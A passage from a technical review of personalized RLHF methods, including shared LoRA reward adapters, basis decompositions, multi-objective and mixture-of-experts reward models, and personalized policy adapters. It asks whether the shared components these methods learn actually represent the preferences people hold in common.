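The personal part can also be much larger than a handful of weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a LoRA adapter for the reward model. Each adapter has two thin matrices. All users share the first, B, but user i has their own second matrix, Wᵢ. B fixes a small set of directions in which the reward model can change, and Wᵢ determines how it changes along them for that user. For a square weight matrix, B and Wᵢ are the same size, so sharing B saves at most half the storage of separate adapters. A developer could add a user by freezing B and fitting a new Wᵢ.

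The paper's theory separates three sources of error. The first falls as the total number of comparisons grows, because every user's data help to estimate B. The second falls only as the individual user provides more comparisons, because only that user's data determine Wᵢ. The third remains however much data there is, unless one small set of directions can express every user's preferences.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five people who had labeled the most comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons each. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the best version predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. On a 6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains are small, given that each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points with 6,190 test comparisons. The best versions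 on both models began by training one adapter on all five people's data before personalizing it. The test also provides little evidence about users with ten comparisons, who are the main reason for sharing parameters.

### Small groups and the worst-off group

Some developers want one policy that treats different groups fairly, rather than a separate model for each user. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this problem by building on MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each known group. MaxMin-RLHF then trains the policy to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

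MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect minorities, but it learns each group's preferences only from that group's data. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons has about ten times the error it would have if it supplied all 10,000. Training may then optimize the policy for preferences that the minority doesn't have.

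SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a shared set of features from all groups and gives each group non-negative weights that sum to one, as LoRe does for individuals. The minority's own data then only have to determine a few weights, which should take far fewer comparisons than fitting a whole reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues also state a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the size of the entire dataset. This cannot hold in general, because if a group supplied no comparisons, its weights would be unknown however much data the other groups provided. The proof measures one group's error on everyone's comparisons, although only the group's own comparisons were used to fit its weights. The analysis by Liu and colleagues is more realistic because it keeps a separate error term for each user's own data.

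One experiment used school mathematics problems and simulated preferences. Correctness made up 20% of the score for both groups, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and detailed, step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows how often the minority preferred each method's answers to those of a policy trained on the true scores, so 50% would mean the method did as well as one trained on the minority's exact preferences.

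| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" is the difference of 20.4 percentage points in the 5% row. Sharing helped when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This may be because a group with enough data of its own loses more from using features fitted mostly to other people than it gains from their data. But MaxMin-RLHF also did better at 1% than at 5% or 10%, which the theory does not predict, so chance may have strongly affected the results.

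In a second experiment, on film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted short, positive ones. SharedRep-RLHF did better at every minority share from 1% to 20%, raising the same win rate by 0.8 to 7.5 points. At a 1% share, it raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for the policy trained on the true scores.

Both methods also require identifying the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues showed that comparisons alone cannot identify this group, because each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point.

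### Why a shared basis is not a consensus

People can share a feature without valuing it in the same way, as in the bluntness example, so a shared basis does not show which values people share. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest looking at the weights, which should be similar across groups for traits the groups share and different for traits they don't.

The 60/40 example shows why this does not work either. The table gives three bases that reproduce the two groups' scores exactly. It lists each basis function's weights on accuracy, bluntness and warmth. All the group weights are non-negative and sum to one.

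| Basis functions | Weights of the 60% group | Weights of the 40% group |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2) and (0, −2, 0) | ½, ½, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |
| (4, −2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (0, 0, 0) | ½, ½, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |

With the first basis, the groups share no function, although they care equally about accuracy. With the second, they share a function that rewards accuracy. With the third, they put equal weight on a function that rewards accuracy and penalizes bluntness, even though 60% of people like bluntness. Each group's total scores are the same in all three models, and so is the average of those scores, so no comparison data could tell the models apart. Any claim about shared values should therefore be based on the totals, not on individual basis functions or weights.

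### A population term plus a deviation

None of the methods so far has a component that is supposed to hold what the population wants. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), by Eldagla and colleagues, adds one. It keeps the shared basis V but writes each user's weights as a population term w̄ plus a personal deviation δᵤ. If e is the list of numbers that a frozen reward model computes for an answer, user u's reward is

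rᵤ = e · V(w̄ + δᵤ).

Multiplying weights by V turns them into a scoring direction, so Vw̄ is the population direction and Vδᵤ is the way user u departs from it. RBD fits V, w̄ and all the deviations at once by minimizing

(average of −log P(actual choice) over all comparisons) + λ_pop |Vw̄|² + λ_δ (average of |Vδᵤ|² over all users).

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The λ_pop penalty discourages a large population direction, and the λ_δ penalty discourages large deviations from it. Eldagla and colleagues chose the strengths by testing combinations on validation data, and they used 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ in their main analysis of the population direction. The penalty on a personal deviation is therefore a thousand times the penalty on a population direction of the same size, and the fit includes a deviation only if it improves the predictions enough. For a new user, RBD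 freezes V and w̄ and fits only the deviation. A user with no data has a deviation of zero and gets the population direction, whereas PReF would score every answer the same for that user.

Unlike LoRe, RBD gives people with more comparisons more influence on the prediction term, but its deviation penalty counts each person once.

### Remixing the basis

We can replace the basis functions with new combinations of them and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any reward or prediction. In matrix terms, V becomes VR and every weight vector w becomes R⁻¹w, where R is any invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel. The earlier switch from "accuracy" to "accuracy minus bluntness" was an example.

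Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this problem in PReF, where either the features or the weights tended to become very large. Their penalty on the weights made training more stable, but it cannot single out one basis, because rotating the features and weights together does not change the size of the weights. LoRe's constraint rules out many remixes, but it still allows all three bases in the table above.

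RBD does not constrain the basis. Both of its penalties apply to the directions Vw̄ and Vδᵤ, which stay the same when the basis functions are remixed. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report these directions and do not interpret individual basis functions. This works for an average but not for common ground, which depends on how the features are defined.

### Moving preferences between the two parts

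A different ambiguity affects the population direction itself. If we add any constant to w̄ and subtract it from every user's deviation, each user's total stays the same, and so does every prediction. The data alone therefore cannot show how much of a preference belongs in the shared part. In the 60/40 example, all of these splits give identical predictions:

| Population term | Deviation of the 60% group | Deviation of the 40% group | Total penalty |
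|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2, 0.6), the population average | (0, 0.8, 0.4) | (0, −1.2, −0.6) | 12.04 |
| (2, 0, 0), the common ground | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, 0) | 16.04 |
| (2, 1, 1), the majority's preferences | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −2, −1) | 20.06 |
| (0, 0, 0), nothing shared | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) | 56.00 |

The last column shows RBD's penalties with strengths of 0.01 and 10, assuming the three features are perpendicular directions of equal length. For the average, the population penalty is 0.01 × 4.4 = 0.044. The squared deviations are 0.8 for the larger group and 1.8 for the smaller one, which average 1.2 over all users, so the deviation penalty is 10 × 1.2 = 12. The common ground has a higher penalty because it is farther from the larger group.

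RBD's population direction is always the average of the users' fitted directions, multiplied by λ_δ/(λ_δ + λ_pop). The formula uses the average because the penalties are squares, and the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest mean squared distance from them. With λ_δ = 10 and λ_pop = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.999. If a developer swapped the two penalty strengths, it would be 0.001, and almost everything people agree on would move into their personal deviations.

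Other penalties would produce a different shared part from the same preferences. Suppose a developer penalized the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, and made the population penalty half as strong as the deviation penalty. If the population's weight on bluntness is m, between 0 and 1, the cost is proportional to

0.5m + 0.6(1 − m) + 0.4(1 + m) = 1 + 0.3m,

which is lowest at m = 0. The same happens for warmth, while accuracy stays at 2, so the population term is (2, 0, 0), exactly the common ground. But this depends on the size of the groups. With a 90/10 split, the cost for bluntness becomes 1 − 0.3m, which is lowest at m = 1, and the population term becomes (2, 1, 1), the majority's own preferences. A method that finds common ground in one population can simply reproduce the majority's taste in another.

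The strength of the deviation penalty matters even if we keep RBD's squared penalties. In the earlier case, each member of the smaller group submits twice as many comparisons. If the penalty on deviations is weak, and the one on the population term is weaker still, each user's fitted direction stays close to their own preferences. The population term then counts people equally and gives bluntness a weight of about 0.2. If the penalty on deviations is very strong, the deviations shrink toward zero and the population term has to fit the pooled comparisons by itself. When two replies differ only in bluntness, 46.7% of the pooled choices favor the blunter one, so the population term now penalizes bluntness, with a weight of about −0.13, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

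Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that gave the best predictions on validation data. This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but accurate predictions are not evidence that the resulting split put shared values in the shared part, because different splits of the same totals predict equally well.

### Should weights be allowed to go negative?

RBD's signed weights differ most clearly from LoRe's constrained weights when there is only one basis function. LoRe must then give every user a weight of one, so all users have the same reward. RBD can give some users a negative weight, which represents the opposite preference. LoRe needs a second function pointing the other way to represent those users. In a test with simulated users, RBD with one function predicted choices as well as LoRe with two.

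Unlike non-negative weights, signed weights can also fall below zero because of noise. If a user has only one weight, this reverses every prediction for that person, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits when Eldagla and colleagues used one basis function on real data. With more basis functions, a reversed weight may not reverse every prediction, but a few mistaken answers could still make a model predict that someone dislikes accuracy.

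If users' weights are non-negative and sum to one, every user's reward model rewards whatever all the basis functions reward. In the first basis of the earlier table, both functions give accuracy a weight of 2, so every new user's weight on it is also 2. A developer might want that guarantee for safety. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding to their model hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety or factuality. But the model's weights can be negative, so a user's reward model could favor unsafe answers. Fixing the weight on such a feature would prevent this.

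The same guarantee makes non-negative weights poor evidence of agreement. If a person dislikes something that every basis function rewards, their model will still reward it, and their objections will look like noise. Higashi found such reversed preferences to be rare for faces but more common for art. Signed weights let a developer check whether people with these preferences exist before deciding which preferences to fix for everyone.

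## What do multi-objective and mixture-of-experts reward models separate?

Learned basis functions have no names, and many different bases can give the same predictions. In a multi-objective reward model, developers instead choose the functions in advance. Each function scores a named quality, such as helpfulness or safety, and a set of weights combines the scores into one reward. Mixture-of-experts reward models usually use unnamed functions but add a gate that sets the weights for each input. Both designs split a reward into parts that someone can inspect, but the parts may correspond to qualities, topics or types of people, and only some of these are relevant to what people agree about.

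### Scoring named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores. They froze an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and fitted one linear layer on top of it to predict ratings from eight datasets. Unlike comparisons, ratings record how much better one response is than another.

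A gate then uses the prompt to set 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. Safety can get a large weight for a prompt likely to draw dangerous answers and a small one for a request for help with mathematics. The gate learns to set these weights from about a million pooled comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the response, and non-negative weights cannot cancel this effect. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This stops the policy from earning reward by padding its answers, but it also removes a preference for longer answers that some users may have.

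ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The Bradley–Terry model that ArmoRM was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

### Where value judgments enter

Choosing which qualities to score is a value judgment. Five of ArmoRM's 19 qualities concern code and one concerns safety, while none measures bluntness, warmth or humor. Rating each quality also involves value judgments. Two of the qualities are called helpfulness, but 200 annotators in the United States rated one and GPT-4 rated the other using a different rubric, so Wang and colleagues kept them separate. Neither set of ratings measures what a wider public would find helpful.

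The weights matter most when qualities conflict. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness with one trained with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. Given the same sexually explicit request, the first model refused outright, while the second also declined to write explicit content but offered a milder romantic scene. Two people could agree on how harmful and how helpful each reply is and still disagree about which one the model should give.

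Reward models for different qualities often conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often two such models ranked a pair of responses the same way. For summaries, the models for overall quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on 43.6% of pairs, slightly less than chance. In dialogue, the two objectives conflicted systematically, so improving one usually made the other worse.

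Developers do not always say how they settle these conflicts. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an early project to train a helpful and harmless assistant gave no guidelines for ranking the two aims, and its developers later adjusted how much each aim counted. ArmoRM's gate learns the weights from data, but developers still exercise judgment when they choose the data. About a third of its comparisons come from a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, so the weights partly reflect GPT-4's trade-offs.

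Even if everyone in the 60/40 example agrees on how accurate, blunt and warm the three replies are, the larger group still ranks the blunt reply first and the smaller group ranks the plain one first, because they weight those scores differently. A gate that reads only the prompt gives both groups the same weights for the same question, so the model ranks the wrong reply first for at least one group. Giving ArmoRM's gate the user's identity would not be enough, because its weights cannot be negative. As with LoRe, the model would also need a separate score for gentleness to represent the smaller group's dislike of bluntness.

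### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Ratings of separate qualities are expensive to collect, so models that rely on them often have little training data. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this by training two outputs on the same features. One output gives a single score and learns from pooled comparisons, while the other scores each quality and learns from ratings. Training minimizes the sum of the two errors, so both kinds of data shape the features.

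This improved the quality scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and about 20,000 rated responses, their mean reached 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 when the model learned from the ratings alone. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 across the benchmark's four main categories, using 20,000 rated responses to ArmoRM's 585,400. The single score also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0, in a test with a 2-billion-parameter model.

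Better prediction does not make the quality scores a measure of agreement. The pooled comparisons now help determine the features behind a score labeled "correctness", which ties that score more closely to the pooled preference. The simplest version of the method also takes a plain mean of the quality scores, including verbosity, so it rewards a longer answer in the same way as a more correct one.

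Zhang and colleagues also prove that a response's mean quality score is at least c times its single score, minus a constant ε. They assume that the qualities, taken together, correlate positively with the pooled preference and that the features are bounded. Bounded features alone make the inequality true for any c if ε is large enough, so the result is informative only when ε is small.

### How a mixture learns from comparisons

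A mixture model needs no list of qualities. It assumes that each choice came from one of K hidden reward functions, the experts, and that a gate gives the probability of each. If gₖ is the gate's weight on expert k and rₖ is that expert's score, then

P(a rater picks A over B) = the sum over k of gₖ / (1 + e^−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))).

This formula averages the experts' probabilities, whereas ArmoRM averages their scores. Suppose two experts match the groups in the 60/40 example and the gate weights them 0.6 and 0.4. For a difference of one unit of bluntness, the experts' 73% and 27% combine into the same 54.6% vote as before, and averaging the scores gives 55%. But for a difference of four units, the mixture predicts 59.6%, while averaging the scores gives 69%. The mixture cannot exceed 60% because the other 40% of people dislike bluntness. A vote that levels off like this is a sign that one score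 cannot describe everyone.

Training usually alternates between two steps. The first step estimates each expert's share of responsibility for each choice. If a rater picks the blunter reply, the first expert's share rises from 0.60 to 0.6 × 0.731 / 0.546, or 0.80. If the rater picks the gentler reply, it falls to 0.36. The second step adjusts each expert to fit the choices it is responsible for, and the gate to predict those shares.

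These shares describe choices, not people. If one rater picks the blunter reply nine times and the gentler one once, the model assigns the nine choices mainly to the first expert and the other mainly to the second. If the data linked all ten choices to one rater, the first expert would be about 4,500 times as likely as the second to account for them. Without that link, a "subpopulation" in a mixture model is a group of comparisons, and one person's choices can fall into several of these groups.

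The hidden groups may not exist. Suppose 20% of raters like bluntness and the other 80% toss a coin. They would produce the same votes as the 60/40 population on every pair that differs only in bluntness, so a mixture with two experts could fit either population. The developer also chooses K, so a mixture will divide people into groups even when their tastes form a continuous spread, as Higashi found that tastes in art do.

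### MiCRo and the wish in the prompt

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a mixture of experts in two stages. In the first, several linear experts on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model learn from ordinary comparisons. A gate sets each expert's weight from the prompt, and a penalty pushes the weights toward equality so that no expert dominates. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and only the gate changes. Its input now also includes a statement of what the user wants, and it learns from 50 such examples for each quality. After each choice, the method raises the weights of the experts that predicted it well and trains the gate to reproduce the new weights.

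Shen and colleagues drew their training data from two datasets in which responses are judged on 14 qualities in total. They made separate comparisons for each quality, mixed them together without labels and dropped every pair in which the same response was better on every quality. The experts were therefore trained on conflicts between qualities rather than between people, and the training data excluded the clearest cases of agreement.

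For each quality, the experimenters then picked the expert that predicted it best. These experts averaged 92.1% accuracy on RPR, a dataset in which each pair comes with two criteria that favor opposite answers, and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings of five qualities. They chose the best expert from the test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The second stage gives a more realistic test:

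| Held-out accuracy | One reward model | MiCRo after stage 2 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% | 71.1% |

MiCRo came close to ArmoRM on one dataset and beat it on the other, using far fewer labels for individual qualities. But MiCRo's gate could adapt because the input described what the user wanted. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were partly synthetic and that real users often don't state their intentions.

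A single Bradley–Terry model provably has a minimum error that grows with the differences between subpopulations. A gate that reads only the prompt doesn't necessarily reduce this error, because the mixture still makes the same prediction for every rater.

### Mixtures of policies and robot movements

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to policies in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*. Each expert is a policy with its own implied score, as in DPO. Mix-DPO uses the same expert weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO uses a gate to set the weights based on the prompt.

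For Mix-DPO, Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews, using comparisons that rewarded positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The three experts shared most of their parameters and started with an equal share of responsibility, 0.33, for each kind of comparison. By the end of training, the average shares were still between 0.31 and 0.35. This separation is slight, though the researchers see it as specialization. One expert wrote more positive reviews, scoring 0.72 for sentiment against 0.62 and 0.63 for the others. The best two experts for grammar were close, at 0.267 and 0.263. Compared with ordinary DPO, the mixture improved sentiment from 0.610 to 0.654 and grammar from 0.216 to 0.241, but informativeness fell from 0.363 to 0.326.

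The MoE-DPO experiment used 25,000 comparisons of film reviews and 25,000 of book reviews. Before the main training, the gate learned to distinguish film prompts from book prompts with about 65% accuracy. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Bohne and colleagues describe the two sets as different user groups, but the sets differ by topic, and one person could easily write both kinds of prompt. They suggest that the gate could also take information about the user as input, but neither experiment tested this.

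*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying differences between people. It trains a reward model for robot control on annotators' comparisons of short recordings of simulated robots. The gate takes the robot's movements as input, and four experts model how its states and actions fit together. When the labels came from 100 annotators, robots trained on this reward averaged 84.3 on six locomotion tasks, compared with 81.6 for two experts and 77.4 for one. On two of five manipulation tasks, one expert did better than four.

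Yuan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of annotators. Four experts had almost no advantage with 10 annotators but a large one with 100, and they conclude that the experts capture different people's criteria. Another of their tests makes this less certain, because the advantage of four experts over one also grew, from about 7 points to about 17, when they flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random. Random flips don't reflect anyone's criteria, so a mixture may just cope better with inconsistent labels, which a larger group of annotators also produces. The gate receives no information about who made each choice, so it cannot assign an annotator to an expert.

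### Making experts legible

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues, a different team from ArmoRM's, tested whether people can understand what such experts do. They kept MiCRo's architecture and added three penalties to its training. The first pushes the gate to use few experts for each prompt, the second spreads the prompts evenly over the experts, and the third discourages the experts' score differences from rising and falling together.

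The first experiment used comparisons of replies from 16 Reddit forums, and the researchers grouped the data into academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. They trained five experts without giving them these categories. Purity is the share of the 50 prompts routed most strongly to an expert that belong to its main category. Specialization is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on the same category.

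| Reddit replies | Accuracy | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 70.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse experts | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

The sparse experts were much easier to label, but they were 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary mixture, a loss of about 40 of the 1,497 test comparisons. Most of the loss came from academic and professional questions, where the gate often gave the most weight to an expert that wasn't the best. In one run, the expert labeled "fiction" was also the most accurate on both categories. Purity can also be misleading by itself, since with different penalty strengths it reached 92% in a model that sent nearly every prompt to the same expert.

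A second experiment trained 20 experts on a large collection of general comparisons. Accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 84.8% for the ordinary mixture and 83.5% for a single reward model, so here legibility lowered accuracy by about one point. Specialization rose from 0.1 to 15.1 points. A language model described each expert from the prompts routed most strongly to it, and most descriptions were of tasks, such as solving competitive mathematics problems, summarizing a text or requesting something illegal.

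Distinct experts were also easier to recombine. The researchers froze these 20 experts and retrained only the gate on 50 examples of a particular taste, such as humor or scientific rigor. Average accuracy over seven tastes rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with 9.6 points to 53.5% for the ordinary mixture. With a different set of training comparisons, the advantage shrank to half a point, with the ordinary mixture reaching 78.7% and the sparse one 79.2%.

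ArmoRM's results show how much the scores available to the gate matter in this test. It picked the funnier answer only 14.3% of the time, and retraining its gate did not change that. In MiCRo's experiments, where the input stated the criterion, ArmoRM was right about humor 94.6% of the time. When the input asks for humor, a gate can use scores for instruction-following, but those scores may not help it infer an unstated taste.

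The prompts routed to an expert show when the model uses it, but not which answers it favors. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by multiplying the gate's weight on an expert by the difference between the expert's scores for two responses, then describing the pairs with the largest products. It also applies the three penalties to these products. With 20 experts on Reddit data, the experts' advantage over the others on their top examples rose from 0.07 points with the earlier sparse method to 3.24 with the new one, but accuracy over all comparisons fell from 70.4% to 68.6%.

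Some of the new descriptions seem to describe personal tastes. One expert scores blunt, sardonic humor higher than polite replies. Another scores concise recommendations higher than long lists, while a third scores detailed advice higher than brief replies. But the data do not show whether these preferences come from different people or from the same people in different conversations.

### Is an expert that everyone uses a consensus?

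The models split their rewards along different lines:

| Model | What the gate reads | What the parts appear to follow |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Prompt | Named qualities, by design |
| MiCRo | Prompt, then also a stated wish | Qualities used to build the data |
| Mix-DPO | Nothing; weights are fixed | Qualities, weakly |
| MoE-DPO | Prompt | Topic |
| PrefMoE | Robot's movements | Unclear; possibly annotators' criteria |
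| Sparse experts | Prompt | Topic and task |

None of these gates takes the rater's identity as input, so two people who send the same prompt get the same expert weights. In the 60/40 example, an expert that rewards bluntness could have a weight of 0.6 on every prompt for everyone, including the 40% of people who oppose bluntness.

Training penalties also determine how widely the model uses each expert. In the tests on Reddit replies, MiCRo's gate gave all five experts almost equal weights on every prompt, as its penalty encourages. Judged by how widely they are used, all five would count as consensus. The sparse design uses few experts per prompt and spreads prompts evenly, so no single expert can serve every prompt. A standard that people apply everywhere, such as accuracy, then has to appear in several experts, which the penalty on similar experts discourages. Still, in the August model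 trained on general comparisons, three of the 20 experts had the same description, exact adherence to format constraints.

A better test would record which rater made each choice and check whether an expert's score predicts every group's choices. If accuracy and bluntness varied independently across the pairs, an expert for accuracy would predict both groups' choices in the 60/40 example. An expert for bluntness would predict the larger group's choices but get most of the smaller group's wrong, however often the gate used it.

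## How can the policy itself be split?

Most of the designs so far split the model that scores answers. Splitting the policy avoids the risk that training on those scores will blend the shared and personal parts again. The personal part can be extra input, added weights, an adjustment to the model's internal state, or a correction made while it generates text. The rest of the policy depends on how the developers trained it, and much of it may be skill at the task rather than values people share.

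### A learned identity before the prompt

Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called P-RLHF, for personalized RLHF, that places extra embeddings in front of the prompt, ten in most of the paper's experiments. These embeddings don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts them for each user, along with the policy's own weights, so that the policy favors the answers that user chose.

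In its main version, user i's embeddings are e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ is the same for everyone and oᵢ is a personal offset. A new user gets e₀ alone, the generic identity. As in Reward Basis Decomposition, one could move a constant from e₀ into every offset without changing any known user's answers. P-RLHF removes this freedom by using each comparison twice. For each one, the loss is

−α log P(choice | user's identity) − (1 − α) log P(choice | generic identity).

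P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the policy's implied scores, as in DPO. The first term fits the user's own choices. The second fits the same choices as if the generic user had made all of them, which is ordinary DPO on pooled data. The generic identity therefore learns the same compromise as pooled training, which depends on who submitted the most labels. In the 60/40 example, the generic identity would lean toward bluntness even though 40% of people dislike it.

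The generic identity can learn a preference that users don't share, as one of Li and colleagues' experiments shows, although they describe it as capturing shared preferences. They simulated new choices for ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, replacing the originals. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one, so they shared no preference about length.

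| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Ordinary DPO | P-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Seven users who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Three users who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| New users, with the generic identity | 55.4% | 55.3% |

For the three users who always wanted less text, the personalized policy wrote nothing, which satisfies that preference as fully as possible. With the generic identity, it wrote summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO and longer than those from the starting policy, reflecting the majority's preference.

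Setting α to 1, which drops the generic term, raised accuracy for the ten known users from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training. Another version of the model built each user's embeddings from a few shared clusters. Although there were only two kinds of user, this version predicted just 51.2% of the minority's choices with two clusters, compared with 94.8% with five. The number of clusters a model needs is therefore a poor guide to how many groups exist.

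P-RLHF also did well on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o, playing the role of each user, judged its best version at least as good as ordinary DPO in 65.8% of cases, even though both policies had access to the users' descriptions of themselves. The test covered only 76 responses to 20 users.

### Private adapters and collective shifts

Other methods learn from what a person has written or labeled in the past rather than from comparisons. They are often tested on LaMP, a benchmark whose tasks include tagging a film, categorizing a news article, rating a product and writing a headline as a particular person would.

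One PEFT Per User (OPPU), a method from 2024, gives each person a private adapter. Developers first train a task model on other users' data, then train an adapter for each user on that person's history (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*). Removing the adapter leaves the task model. But the adapter can also learn preferences that many users share. If the task model's headlines are slightly too long for nearly everyone, nearly every private adapter will learn the same correction.

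In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate such common corrections from personal ones. They ran a model on each user's queries with and without relevant information about that user, and measured the average change in its hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. On three LaMP tasks, one to four directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these changes. Along the leading direction, the changes tended to go the same way for different users, while along the others they scattered around zero. Some of the common shift may come from the extra text in every personalized query.

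PerFit trains a collective shift on everyone's data and then a personal shift for each user on top of it. Each shift changes a hidden state h to

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Rh gives the values of h along a few directions, Wh + b gives new values for them, and Rᵀ converts the difference into a change in the full hidden state. The components of h outside those directions stay the same. PerFit used 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU on average. It tagged films more accurately, at 63.0% against 60.0%, but did slightly worse at paraphrasing tweets, with a word-overlap score of 0.525 against 0.539.

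The order of training determines the split. The collective shift is trained first and learns whatever one adjustment can fit across all users, and the personal shifts learn from what is left. Penalty strengths similarly affected the split in Reward Basis Decomposition. In both methods, the shared part can contain a compromise that favors the majority.

It can also contain a lot of ordinary task knowledge. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama-2-7B model with no training on the task tagged films correctly only 3.2% of the time. Training on other users' data raised this to 47.0%, and adding OPPU's private adapters raised it to 61.9%. About three quarters of the total improvement came before any personalization. A model can gain much of that early improvement just by learning which 15 tags are available and how to format its answer.

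### Generating an adapter from a short code

A private adapter needs enough data to train it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, avoid training one for each user by adjusting a shared adapter with a short personal code. Their method, LatentPersonal, inserts the user's code z between a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, B and A:

ΔW = B diag(z) A.

Each number in z scales one of the adapter's directions. An encoder infers z from a few of the user's past interactions, so the model needs no further training for a new user. During training, the encoder receives some of a person's interactions and the adapted model learns to reproduce others. A penalty limits how much information z can carry, which makes it less likely to store the details of individual examples.

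Negative numbers in z let users push the model in opposite directions, as negative weights do in a reward basis. Setting z to zero removes the adapter and leaves the pretrained model, so any improvement over that model has to come from the personal code z, even if every user wants it. An auditor who treated the model at z = 0 as representing the users' common preferences would miss such improvements.

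### How much of an adapter is personal?

Sui and colleagues tested how much OPPU's private adapters have in common. They trained adapters for about 100 users on each of three LaMP tasks and for 49 users on a fourth. Each adapter changes 64 weight matrices. For each matrix, they used one set of users to find the 32 output directions that best captured those users' updates, then measured how much of the energy (the sum of the squared numbers) in other users' updates lay along the same directions.

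The 32 directions make up 0.8% of the 4,096 available. Random directions captured 0.78% of the energy, while the directions learned from other users captured between 54.1% and 67.9%. But fine-tuning a model on similar examples might produce similar changes no matter who wrote them. As a control, the researchers shuffled the examples among imaginary users, keeping the group sizes the same, and trained a new set of adapters.

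| Task | Energy captured, real users' directions | Energy captured, shuffled users' directions |
|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categorization | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Scholarly titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweet paraphrasing | 62.0% | 46.2% |

The shuffled directions captured between two thirds and four fifths as much energy as the real ones, so most of the overlap does not depend on keeping a person's examples together. The remaining 14 to 21 percentage points do depend on it, and probably reflect common ways in which people differ, such as how long their titles tend to be.

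Energy also doesn't depend on sign. If one user's adapter moves the model 3 units along a direction and another's moves it 3 units the opposite way, that direction captures both updates completely. By this measure, the two adapters would have everything in common, although the users want opposite things.

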